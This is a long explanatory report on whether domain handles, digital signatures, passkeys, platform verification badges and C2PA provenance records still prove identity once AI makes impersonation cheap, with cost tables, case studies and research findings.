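AI has not made it easier to impersonate an organisation under its exact domain. A model that can perfectly imitate a reporter's writing still cannot add a DNS record to nytimes.com. To do that, an attacker has to break into the DNS account or trick someone with access to it, perhaps with a cloned voice. If access to that account is reasonably secure, the check survives cheap AI impersonation and protects newspapers, universities, companies and public bodies whose domains people already know.

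A lookalike handle costs about $10 a year for a .com domain, which won't deter anyone who hopes for a $10,000 payment. AI also makes the lookalike more convincing, since a model can fill its website with plausible articles in an hour.

Requiring a separate domain for each account would make sockpuppets more expensive. At $10 a year per domain, 1,000 sockpuppets would cost $10,000 a year, compared with a one-off $100 for phone verification at ten cents each. But Bluesky doesn't require a domain, and doing so would exclude more than 99% of its current users. An operator who wants domain handles can also create 1,000 subdomains under a single $10 domain, for one cent each. These handles visibly share an owner, so they suit a fake newsroom better than accounts posing as unconnected citizens.

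Separate domains can be even cheaper for a short campaign. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues note that buyers can cancel a new registration within a few days and pay as little as $0.10. The Bluesky handle should then become invalid at the next check, but by then the account will already have posted.

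## Messages and accounts signed with a cryptographic key

A domain handle links an account to a domain name. A valid digital signature on a message proves that someone holding a particular private key signed that exact text.

On Bluesky, software signs everything users post, but for most users the key sits on the server that hosts their account. The signature therefore proves that the server published the post for that account. Someone who broke into the server could post from any account it hosts, with valid signatures.

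### Signing and checking

A simplified example with small numbers shows the arithmetic behind RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. Suppose a company's finance director publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as her public key and keeps the number 7 secret.

1. Her software reduces the message "Pay invoice 4471" to a short number called a hash, say 4.
2. It raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
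3. The accountant's software raises 16 to the power of 3 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
4. It computes the hash of the message it received. That is also 4, so the signature is valid.

If a fraudster changes the invoice number, the hash changes too and step 4 fails. To sign a new message, the fraudster needs the 7, which is easy to find here because anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate it. A typical RSA key uses a 617-digit number, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one on today's computers.

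Imitating the director more closely doesn't help a fraudster forge her signature, because her software chose her private key at random and nothing in her emails or voice reveals it. The fraudster could still resend a message she had signed, and it would pass the signature check again. Practical systems therefore sign a date, a recipient or a one-time number along with the message.

### Whose key is it?

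An attacker doesn't have to forge the director's signature if the accountant can be led to accept the attacker's key as hers. There are five common ways to learn whose key is whose:

| Method | How the accountant gets the key | What an impostor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | An organisation that her software trusts has signed a statement linking the key to a name or domain | Deceive or hack one such organisation |
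| Web of trust | People she trusts have signed the key | Get one careless person to sign |
| First-contact continuity | Her app remembers the first key it saw and warns her if it changes | Make contact first |
| Safety number | She and the director compare digits derived from their keys | Fake the conversation in which they compare |
| Public key log | Her app looks the key up in a record that the director's phone also checks | Add a false key and finish before anyone notices |

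Certificate authorities secure nearly all websites, but most certificates show only that the applicant controlled the domain, so the owner of a lookalike domain can get one too. Browsers also trust many authorities, and a failure at any of them can endanger any site. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on about 300,000 people, most of them in Iran.

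Public logs were a response to such failures. The makers of major browsers now expect authorities to log each website certificate, so a domain's owner can spot one they never requested. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage keep similar logs of their users' keys. These logs make it hard for the operator to alter old entries unnoticed, but they expose a false key only after someone has added it, and an impersonator who can finish within hours may be done before anyone notices.

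The web of trust comes from PGP, a 1990s email encryption program whose users met and signed each other's keys. It never spread far beyond specialists. AI-run sockpuppets could sign one another's keys without limit, so a signature should count only if a chain of signatures connects it to someone the reader already trusts.

Most messaging apps rely on checking that a contact's key is still the one they saw at first contact. This protects a long-running chat with a friend, but it doesn't stop someone from writing from a new number and claiming to be that friend with a new phone. Most warnings about a changed key have an innocent cause, such as a new phone, and a real attack triggers the same warning.

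Signal and WhatsApp use keys to ensure that only the right phones can take part in a chat, though they don't sign each message. Two people can check this by comparing their safety numbers, the 60 digits each app can show, computed from both people's public keys. If someone is secretly relaying the messages between them, the two phones show different digits.

Friends used to be able to compare the digits over the phone because they knew each other's voices. Voice cloning makes that less safe, since an attacker who controls the call can read out whatever digits the listener expects. Scanning the code on each other's screens in person still works. But matching digits show only that nobody is intercepting the messages, so they will match even if one of the two people is an impostor.

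### Where the attacks go instead

An attacker who can't compute a private key can try to use it without the owner's consent. Malware on the director's laptop may be able to sign anything with her key, and so may a thief who has her phone and its PIN.

Account recovery is often even easier to exploit. Without it, people who lose their phones would be locked out permanently. But if a help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds like the director, an attacker can get in with a cloned voice. A company can instead require a second device or an in-person visit. It can also alert the old phone and wait two days before registering the new key, which gives the real owner time to object.

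Attackers can also trick the key holder into acting for them. In early 2025 Google described Russian-backed hackers who sent people malicious QR codes, some disguised as invitations to Signal groups. Scanning one linked the hackers' device to the victim's account, so new messages reached both the victim and the hackers. Similarly, a director who believes a well-written lie about a supplier may sign the payment herself, and her genuine signature will make the fraud more convincing. AI makes such lies easier to write and tailor.

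### Passkeys

Passkeys use signatures for ordinary logins. When someone creates a passkey, their phone or password manager makes a new key pair for that one site and sends the site the public key. At each login the site sends a random number, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number together with the site's domain.

A passkey is tied to the domain it was created for, which defeats most fake login pages. A model can write a convincing email that leads to paypa1.com, but the phone won't offer the PayPal passkey there. A password lacks this protection because its owner can type it into any site.

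Attackers can still get into an account protected by a passkey in other ways. Malware can steal the file that keeps a browser logged in. Many sites also accept a password or a texted code as a fallback, so an attacker can bypass the passkey. Apple and Google copy passkeys between a user's devices through a cloud account, which makes that account a valuable target.

A passkey also doesn't show other users who runs an account or whether that person runs others. Someone posing as a senator can protect the fake account with a passkey as easily as the senator can protect the real one, and a single phone can hold passkeys for hundreds of sockpuppets.

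By December 2024, Google had 800 million accounts with passkeys and Amazon had 175 million customers using them. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, counted more than 15 billion accounts that could use a passkey, whether or not their owners had set one up. Use has probably grown in the two years since.

### Keys do not count people

One laptop core can keep tens of thousands of signed identities active, as the first section described. A market for AI agents shows what can happen when such identities can vote.

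ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents list themselves and receive reviews, so that agents from different companies can decide whom to trade with. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Every entry comes from a wallet, which is essentially a key pair, and anyone can make more wallets. The rule against owners reviewing their own agents applies only to their registered wallets, so an owner can get around it by using a new wallet.

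Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 reviews from three blockchains, up to 13 May 2026. To find Sybil reviewers, they traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer, then which wallet had first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source. On Base, the blockchain with the most reviews, they flagged 90.6% of reviewers and 92.6% of reviews.

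Some reviews also came with a claimed proof of payment, which should suggest a real customer. Of the 770 such reviews on Base, 713 were flagged. That is again 92.6%, so claiming a payment made no difference to the flagging rate.

Xiong and colleagues explain this by noting that nobody verifies the proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Their data also suggest another explanation. On Base, 669 reviews included a payment code, and every code matched a completed payment, nearly always into an account shared by one marketplace. Most of the claimed payments therefore seem to have happened. Even if someone checked that payments were real, an operator could pay its own agent, recover most of the money and then leave a review with a genuine receipt.

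The flag is only indirect evidence, because unrelated people can share a first funder, for example if they all bought their first cryptocurrency from the same exchange. The study calls its groups "candidate" campaigns. It had no independent list of fake reviewers to test the method against, so the method's error rate is unknown. It also didn't establish whether the reviews cost anyone money.

But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets were never used again. On another blockchain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, 73% of which gave a score of exactly 70. Independent customers would be unlikely to behave so uniformly, even in a market built for programs, where automation alone would be little evidence of manipulation.

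Fake reviews cost very little, whatever their true share. The median fee for a review on Base was $0.0027, so 10,000 fake reviews with valid signatures would cost about $27, plus the fees for funding new wallets. By comparison, 10,000 phone verifications at ten cents each would cost $1,000. The typical agent needed only one extra top score to lift its average above 90 out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each funder instead of each wallet. That would make attacks harder, though an attacker could still fund wallets from many separate sources.

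### Machines that sign their requests

Signatures can also identify programs that don't pose as people. Automated traffic made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to figures cited by Porcelli, and much of it is useful, such as traffic from search engine crawlers. A crawler normally identifies itself with a line of text that any other program can copy.

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), lets websites identify crawlers by cryptographic signature. A crawler's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address. The crawler signs its requests and includes a header giving the keys' location. The website fetches the right key and checks the signature. A scraper can no longer pass as Google's crawler on a site that makes this check.

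A scraper that imitates a browser can still pass as a person by leaving out the signature, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests with a cryptographic key. A site that blocked every unsigned request would block its human readers too. Honest bot operators gain from signing because sites can let them through, but the remaining traffic is still a mixture of people and undeclared machines. To separate those, people would need a way to prove they are human, which is the purpose of personhood credentials.

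A crawler that signs its requests can still misbehave. A site can block that crawler by name, but its operator can come back with a new key and a $10 domain.

### Could AI break the signatures themselves?

All these uses depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from its matching public key. Mathematical research could find a way to do this, and AI models now do a good deal of that research.

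AI models have already broken one signature scheme, though nobody depended on it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had attacked two challenge keys for HAWK-256, a version of a scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a few hours on one server produced keys that could sign just as the originals could. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme by a different mathematical route. One purpose of the candidate stage is to expose such weaknesses before a scheme is adopted.

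The results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 concern two schemes that NIST has already adopted as standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys. Cryptographers designed both to withstand quantum computers, which could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures if anyone built one large enough. Their security depends on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, being hard to solve. Both schemes use lattices with extra algebraic structure to keep keys small.

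An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic published it alongside three papers whose results support the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). False rumours that AI had broken RSA had circulated for two weeks beforehand.

A panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance concluded that it falls far short of breaking either standard. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

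A lattice in these schemes consists of k blocks of size n, and the attack takes roughly n^(p(k) log n) steps, where p(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected, so larger blocks add less security than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, which increases the exponent.

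CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and says the key question is whether improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that a single discovery does not break both. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

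A separate discovery is harder to judge because nobody has published it. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use" but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was valid and unrelated to the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

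The NSA's accompanying guidance offers at most a hint. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. But the agency does not call those methods broken, and none of them is currently approved for such networks. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. They may well be right, but outsiders can't assess the discovery while its details are secret.

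A practical method of forging a widely used type of signature would be far worse than a stolen key, because it would work against every account that relied on that type. Once someone had turned the method into software, each further forgery might take almost no effort.

Organisations have a chance to replace signatures in time because a forged login works only while the site still accepts the old kind of key, whereas a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. Old documents are harder to protect than logins. Once a signature scheme is broken, anyone could produce a contract dated 2026 with a valid signature, and the parties would need independent evidence, such as a trusted timestamp, to show which contracts existed then. A June 2026 executive order set a 2031 deadline for moving digital signatures on the most important US systems to post-quantum schemes.

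## Verification badges given or sold by platforms

A domain handle helps only readers who already know the domain. Verification badges are meant to help everyone else, but readers still have to know what the platform checked, and badges with very different meanings can look almost identical.

### Four badges that look alike

| Badge | What it proves | Who is to blame when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
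| Notability | Platform staff believe the account belongs to the well-known person or organisation it names | The platform |
| Subscription | Someone paid for the account and passed a few light checks | Nobody vouched for the name, but the platform is to blame if it implied otherwise |
| Document or face check | Someone presented an identity document that seemed genuine and matched the account | The platform and any contractor that ran the check |
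| Delegated | A named organisation vouches for the account | That organisation, then the platform that chose to trust it |

Platforms can use more than one basis for granting a badge. Meta sells a badge that requires both a subscription and an identity document, and a blue check on X can come from a subscription or an employer.

Twitter introduced notability badges, the oldest kind, in 2009, shortly after the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued it over an account in his name. They address impersonation directly, but staff have to judge who is important and whether the evidence is real. In 2022 ProPublica exposed a scheme that got Instagram badges for jewellers, cryptocurrency entrepreneurs and others by passing them off as musicians, using songs and paid articles as evidence. AI can now produce such songs and articles for almost nothing, so a notability check based on online evidence does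 not survive.

### From notability to payment on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon began selling the blue check for $8 a month. Within days, someone bought one for a fake account of the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Lilly's shares fell more than 4% in one day, according to Malwarebytes' *EU fines X $140m*, though the tweet may not have caused the fall. Other buyers posed as Tesla, Donald Trump and Tony Blair.

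For a few months, the same mark appeared beside accounts that Twitter had vetted and accounts that had only paid. From April 2023 the company, soon renamed X, removed the old badges from people who didn't subscribe. Many celebrities lost theirs, and more impostors appeared with blue checks (Fortune, 2024). A year later, X began giving free checks to accounts followed by more than 2,500 paying subscribers, so some of the celebrities got a check back without asking.

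The current rules are stricter than those of November 2022. X requires a confirmed phone number, a name and photograph, recent activity and no signs of deception. Subscribers who change their name, handle or photograph lose the checkmark until staff review the account again, which makes it harder to buy a badge as one person and then pose as another. But according to X's help page, the checkmark does not mean X has verified the holder's ID. Subscribers can verify their ID separately.

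X also has a gold check for organisations and a grey one for governments and multilateral bodies. An organisation with a gold check can give a blue check to affiliated accounts, such as those of its staff. This check is the same colour as the paid one.

### The European decision

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. According to Brussels Signal (2026), €45 million of it was for the blue check. The rest was for X's advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted public data.

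The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits designs that deceive users, though it doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. The European Commission objected that X called accounts "verified" when anyone could buy that status and X did not meaningfully check who was behind them. This made it hard for users to judge which accounts were authentic, according to the announcement reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

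Republicans in the US House of Representatives called the decision censorship, but that charge doesn't fit this part of it, which concerned what X told users about its own badge and did not require X to remove any posts. They also drew attention to one of the decision's examples, a Donald Duck parody account with a blue check. It is a weak example of a dangerous impostor because few people would be fooled by it. Tech Policy Press argues that X could probably have avoided the finding by plainly telling all its users that the badge's meaning had changed. X did not explain the change on a help page until July 2024, more than a year after it had ended the old system.

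Musk responded to the fine by closing the Commission's advertising account, which had not run paid ads in two years, as noted in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. It has since replaced the word "verified" with "Premium" for users in the European Economic Area, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The mark remains, and X calls the situation "business as usual" on its help page.

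The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a plan for the other two breaches, which concern advertisements and researchers' access to data, and doesn't mention the blue check. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's appeal, and the Commission said it was ready to defend its position in court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

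"Premium" is a more accurate word for what X checks, but users may not notice the new word because the symbol looks the same as the one they learned to trust on Twitter.

### Paying for reach

X also places subscribers' replies higher in conversations, and more expensive subscriptions get a bigger boost. Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, argue that this amplifies scams, because a paying fraudster gets the same boost as a paying public institution. They write for BEUC, a European consumer advocacy group that has filed a complaint against Meta, TikTok and Google over financial scams.

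The second step of the argument is that a post resembles an advertisement if someone pays X to show it to more people. X treats it as an ordinary post and leaves it out of its advertising archive, so outsiders can't see who paid to reach whom. This seems right for replies, where X openly sells priority.

Samyn and Rossetti's claim about the main feed is weaker. They write that nearly all the dubious investment schemes users find there carry a blue check, but they give no measurements. If most posts in the feed come from subscribers, most scams in it will too, even if subscribers are no more dishonest than anyone else. They also give the wrong price for a badge, $3 a month. That subscription includes some priority for replies but no badge, and subscriptions with a badge start at $8.

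Lopes Buarque (2025) studied X during the anti-migrant and anti-Muslim riots in Britain in summer 2024. She found that accounts with blue checks played a pivotal role in spreading posts that incited violence. One of them was Musk's own account, which would reach an enormous audience even without a badge. The finding can't separate the effect of paid ranking from the effect of already having many followers.

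### What a paid badge costs an attacker

Paid badges are defensible because the platform and the police can trace payments, and a fee that is small for one person becomes expensive for someone running thousands of accounts.

The second claim is easy to test. X charges from $8 a month, or $84 a year, for a subscription with a check. Phone verification adds about ten cents per account at the average price given earlier, and possibly less, since X accepts the same number on up to ten accounts. The first month then costs:

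| Attack | Phone checks | Badges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One impersonator with a badge | $0.10 | $8 | $8.10 |
| 10,000 sockpuppets, none with a badge | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 sockpuppets, 100 with badges | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |
| 10,000 sockpuppets, all with badges | $1,000 | $80,000 | $81,000 |

Suppose the 10,000 accounts can earn their operator $50,000 in that month. Buying badges for all of them would make the attack unprofitable, so the defence holds in that case. Keeping the badges for a year would cost $840,000 at the annual price. But the operator can buy badges for 100 accounts that write posts and use the other 9,900 to like and repost them. That would cost $1,800. To stop this, X would have to ignore likes and reposts from all accounts without a badge, including those of most legitimate users.

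The operator may not have to pay $8 either. In February 2025, X's *Premium+ Price Adjustment* listed the same subscription at 3,650 naira a month in Nigeria, about $2.40 at the time. At that price, badges for all 10,000 accounts and the phone checks would cost about $25,000, making the attack profitable again. The operator would need a way to pay as a Nigerian customer, and X has since changed some local prices. Lower prices are fair to honest users in poorer countries, but they create the same problem as cheap phone numbers.

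Suspensions protect against impersonation more than the fee alone does, because X doesn't refund suspended subscribers. In the Riga test described earlier, X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks. If it removed badged accounts at the same rate, an impersonator would have spent $45 on first-month fees and phone checks for each account that survived. Nobody seems to have measured the removal rate for subscribers, and X loses a customer whenever it suspends one.

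The payment trail left by a purchased badge is of limited use. It leads to the cardholder, who may be a victim of card theft or someone who bought the subscription as a gift. Readers can't see it. It may help investigators weeks later, but by then an impersonator who needed the account for only an afternoon will have finished.

Paid badges survive AI impersonation only in the narrow sense that AI doesn't lower the fee. They never proved who anyone was, and the fee did not stop the fake Eli Lilly account.

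### Badges that require a document

Meta began selling Meta Verified on Instagram and Facebook in 2023. Subscribers must submit a government ID that matches the name and photograph on their profile. The ID is much stronger evidence than a phone number, and is harder for an impersonator to provide than a fee. Meta also promises to watch for accounts that impersonate subscribers, so people have to pay for extra protection from a problem on Meta's own platforms.

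When Meta began selling badges, accounts that had earned one for being notable kept it. The same blue badge can therefore mean either that Meta's staff once recognised a public figure or that a subscriber showed a passport. A matching passport proves only that the name is real, so a man named Chris Martin can get a badge without being the singer of Coldplay.

Subscriber numbers are hard to find. Meta's 2025 results combined badge revenue with other income, such as paid messaging on WhatsApp, so outsiders couldn't work out how many people had bought a badge.

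LinkedIn doesn't charge for verification. Members can show a government ID to an outside company such as Persona or Clear, or confirm their workplace, often by entering a code sent to a work email address. The profile's verification details show which of these the member did. The difference matters to someone dealing with a supposed recruiter, because access to a company's email is evidence that a person works there and an ID check isn't.

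LinkedIn said in 2025 that more than 80 million members had verified something about themselves. The figure combines all verification methods, so it doesn't show how many people provided a document. Only about one in fifteen of LinkedIn's roughly 1.2 billion members had verified anything, so a missing badge was weak evidence that an account was fake. The number of verified members has probably grown since.

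Badges based on document checks are the most vulnerable to AI at enrolment, though a check that reads the signed chip in a passport is much harder to fool than one that accepts photographs.

### Bluesky's trusted verifiers

Bluesky added blue checks in April 2025. It grants them to accounts it considers authentic and notable, and also lets selected organisations, called trusted verifiers, grant them. The New York Times and Wired were among the first trusted verifiers.

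When the New York Times verifies a reporter on Bluesky, its account publishes a signed record containing the reporter's permanent identifier, current handle and display name. Bluesky's app shows a check if the record comes from an account on its list of trusted verifiers. If the reporter changes their handle or display name, the record no longer matches and the check disappears. Readers can tap the check to see who granted it.

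This fixes the weakness of domain handles that the two Dylan Freedmans illustrated, because readers no longer have to know the newspaper's real domain. The owner of nytimes-newsroom.com can also publish a verification record for the fake reporter, but the app ignores it because the owner's account isn't on the list. This approach could also help a columnist like Conor Sen, who has a well-known employer but no famous domain of his own.

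Delegation also gives the decision to an organization that already knows the person. A newspaper knows its reporters from payroll and the office, so its check survives cheap AI impersonation as long as it confirms accounts through those channels and not through a message from someone who sounds like a colleague.

A careless verifier could still give checks to impostors, and a hacker who took over a verifier's account could try to. Bluesky said at launch that its moderators would review verifications. It can also remove an organisation from its list of verifiers, which removes every check that depended on that organisation alone. The company therefore remains the final authority in its own app, but other apps on the same protocol can choose different verifiers. People without a suitable employer or much public profile can use only the domain check.

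The records are public, so outsiders can count how many accounts each organisation has verified. This makes a verifier's decisions easier to audit than those made inside Meta or X.

### How many impostors have badges?

The largest study of impostors on social media doesn't answer this question. In *The Imitation Game*, Acharya, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024) looked for accounts imitating 2,847 well-known brands on X, Instagram, Telegram and YouTube between May and October 2023. They searched for each brand's name alone and with words such as "support", "help" and "recover", and collected 1,310,962 accounts, about 92% of them on X.

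They then removed accounts that were probably harmless and kept those whose usernames resembled a brand's. Some usernames had a small misspelling (paypal7), some added a plausible word (apple_support_US), and some did both (amaz0n_h3lp_ds3k). This left 349,411 accounts imitating 2,625 brands. About a third displayed an official logo, and more than 98% of the scam accounts were still active when the team checked.

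A suspicious username doesn't prove fraud, but some outside evidence supports the method. The team reported email addresses and payment links from the accounts' posts to PayPal, which had already restricted at least 43% of the roughly 16,000 it examined.

The count may also miss many impostors. The team discarded 927,767 accounts whose usernames did not resemble the brand, reasoning that these would deceive fewer people. This excluded any account with a display name like "amazon tech support" but an unrelated username. X shows the display name first and in bold, so many readers may not notice that the username is unrelated.

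Acharya and colleagues describe verification badges as ineffective and even counterproductive, because impostors obtain them and look more official. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not measure it themselves. They removed all 8,415 accounts with badges from their data and assumed these were legitimate, because nobody had reliably counted the scammers among them. Their data therefore can't show how often impostors have badges.

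The study does show that badges had not solved brand impersonation. Hundreds of thousands of lookalike accounts operated without a badge, as did copies of famous users on Bluesky. A badge can protect customers from these accounts only if customers notice that it is missing.

### When someone else is using the account

Around the beginning of October 2026, hackers took over Microsoft's official X account, which has more than 13 million followers, and used it to draw attention to a cryptocurrency named after Clippy, the animated paperclip that once offered advice in Microsoft Office (Endicott, *Clippy is back in the news for a very strange reason*, 2 October 2026). It looked like a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up a cheap asset and sell it to the people they have persuaded.

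Microsoft confirmed two unauthorised posts, according to Fox News' *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026). The first shared a post from a Clippy-themed account and mentioned bringing the paperclip back. The second seemed to apologise for the first.

The hackers were using Microsoft's own account, so they didn't have to imitate it. Whatever X had checked when it verified the company was still true, and the badge appeared beside the hackers' posts because X attaches it to the account rather than to whoever is posting. X's rule about changes of name or photograph didn't help, since the hackers wanted to keep both. A delegated badge would also have stayed in place.

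Strict verification can make hijacking more attractive, because an impostor who can't get a badge for a fake Microsoft account has more reason to steal the real one. Platforms that verify organisations carefully therefore also need to protect those organisations' accounts, for example by requiring passkeys to log in and a second person's approval for posts about money.

### Country labels

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where an account appears to be based, in a profile panel that also lists when the account joined and how often it has changed its username. The location can serve as a clue that the account holder did not choose to provide, but it is not a badge, because nobody vouches for the account.

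Within days, users found that popular accounts posing as American patriots seemed to operate from abroad. One, MAGA NATION, had nearly 400,000 followers and a label placing it in Eastern Europe. A location label can expose a sockpuppet without naming its operator, and an attacker can't avoid it by writing better English.

The location label can also mislead. X infers the location partly from internet connections, so travel or a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another place, can produce the wrong country. X acknowledged errors soon after the launch and adds a notice when it suspects that someone is hiding their location. Even a correct label shows only where an account is based, and someone who claims to be American may be an American living in Warsaw.

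The labels exposed accounts whose operators had not expected them, but a new operation can prepare for them. The Cambridge researchers found that vendors of fake accounts already sell ways around the label. One method is to buy access to a residential proxy before the first post. The proxy relays traffic through an ordinary home connection in the chosen country, such as the United States, and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN. Proxy sellers often charge by the gigabyte, so text posts, which use very little data, cost little to send.

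## Provenance records attached to images, video and audio

A provenance record belongs to a single file, such as a photograph, video clip or voice recording, while a verification badge stays beside an account whatever it posts. The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Apps show users records that follow the standard as Content Credentials.

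A valid C2PA record proves that a signer on a recognised list made certain statements about a file, and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since. The statements can still be wrong or misleading, and C2PA warns that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". For example, a photograph of a staged scene gets the same kind of record as a photograph of a real event.

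The record also doesn't show who is posting the file. If a news photographer takes a genuine picture of a senator and an impostor posts it from a fake account in the senator's name, the record is still valid. The same is true when a thousand sockpuppets post real holiday photographs that other people took. Provenance records can therefore help against fake footage of a real person, but they do little about fake accounts.

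### How a record works

Take an invented example, a photographer whose camera supports C2PA and who is covering a flood.

1. The camera writes a few statements about the picture, such as the time and the fact that a camera captured it. An image generator would write that AI made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the image, like the short number in the earlier RSA example, and adds that to the statements.
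3. It signs the whole package with a private key. This key identifies the camera or its maker, not the photographer.
4. It attaches a certificate that links the key to the maker.
5. A viewer's software later recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate connects the signer to a trust list.

The trust list matters because anyone can make a key and sign a record claiming that a camera took a picture. C2PA (2025) also keeps a list of trusted time-stamping services. A trusted time stamp lets someone checking the file years later confirm that the maker's certificate was still valid when the maker signed the file.

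Most photographs are edited before publication. If the photographer crops the flood picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new record that lists the crop and includes the camera's record. If she combines two pictures, the new record includes the history of both.

A viewer can't fully check the older records in that tree, because the edited file usually doesn't contain the original pixels to compare with the original hash. The editing program checks each picture when the photographer imports it and records the result, and the viewer has to trust that the program did this properly. Edits can also go unlisted. If she crops the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the new signer vouches for the cropped picture without mentioning the crop.

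Apple (2026) argues that, under C2PA, a failure anywhere in the editing chain can compromise the result without the viewer noticing. Apple was launching a rival system, but C2PA's own account of how it handles older records largely supports the criticism.

### Recovering a lost record

Uploading a file, resizing it or converting it to another format can remove its provenance record, and a screenshot is a new file without the record.

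A watermark can survive some of these changes because it is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, which software can detect but people don't notice. In C2PA's scheme, the watermark helps software find a copy of the lost record in online storage. Software can also search by fingerprint, a compact description of what the picture looks like that can be made without changing the picture.

The recovered record describes the original file, which may differ from the copy the reader sees. The hash in the record won't match a screenshot, so someone still has to compare the screenshot with the original.

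Google's SynthID watermark identifies content as coming from a particular company's AI tools. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding it to images alongside C2PA records, and in July it extended the watermark to audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record carries more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI also released a public tool that checks for both. If the tool finds neither, it reaches no conclusion, because someone may have removed them. At launch it covered only OpenAI's own content, so it could not identify fakes made with another company's model.

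### Naming the creator

The core C2PA standard leaves out people's names, partly because naming a photographer can endanger them. An optional extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets creators add their names. The flood photographer could use her own credential to sign a statement that she took the picture, and the file would then carry her signature as well as the camera maker's.

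The Creator Assertions Working Group advises treating the camera's signature and the photographer's signature as independent evidence. That makes sense, since a photographer can be telling the truth about taking a picture even if her camera is flawed. As with any key, her signature helps only readers who know whose credential it is, for example because a newspaper they trust issued it.

### What a missing record means

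A valid record from a reliable camera is good evidence that a picture is genuine, but most genuine pictures have no record, so a missing one is very weak evidence that a picture is fake.

Suppose a share f of the photographs of some event are fake, none of the fakes has a valid camera record, and a share r of the genuine ones do. The chance that a photograph without a record is fake is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − r)).

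If one photograph in ten is fake, this gives:

| Genuine photographs with a record | Chance that one without a record is fake |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 95% | 69.0% |

At 1%, a missing record raises the reader's suspicion from 10% to 10.1%. Real conditions are probably much closer to that row than to the others. iPhones, for example, had no built-in provenance feature before September 2026.

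Asked whether people should distrust media without a provenance record, C2PA answers "Maybe." It says it doesn't want such media to become second-class, but that aim is hard to reconcile with treating a missing record as a warning. The warning is useful only when nearly all genuine files have records, and by then people who can't or won't attach them will look like forgers.

Someone passing off an AI video as real wants to remove the record showing that AI made it, which takes no skill. Getting a false record that a camera took it is much harder, because the attacker has to obtain a trusted key or fool a trusted device. Records are therefore better at supporting genuine footage than at exposing fakes. The Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) sees the purpose of C2PA shifting toward supporting genuine footage in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report that draws on the wartime experience of Ukraine's public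 broadcaster.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

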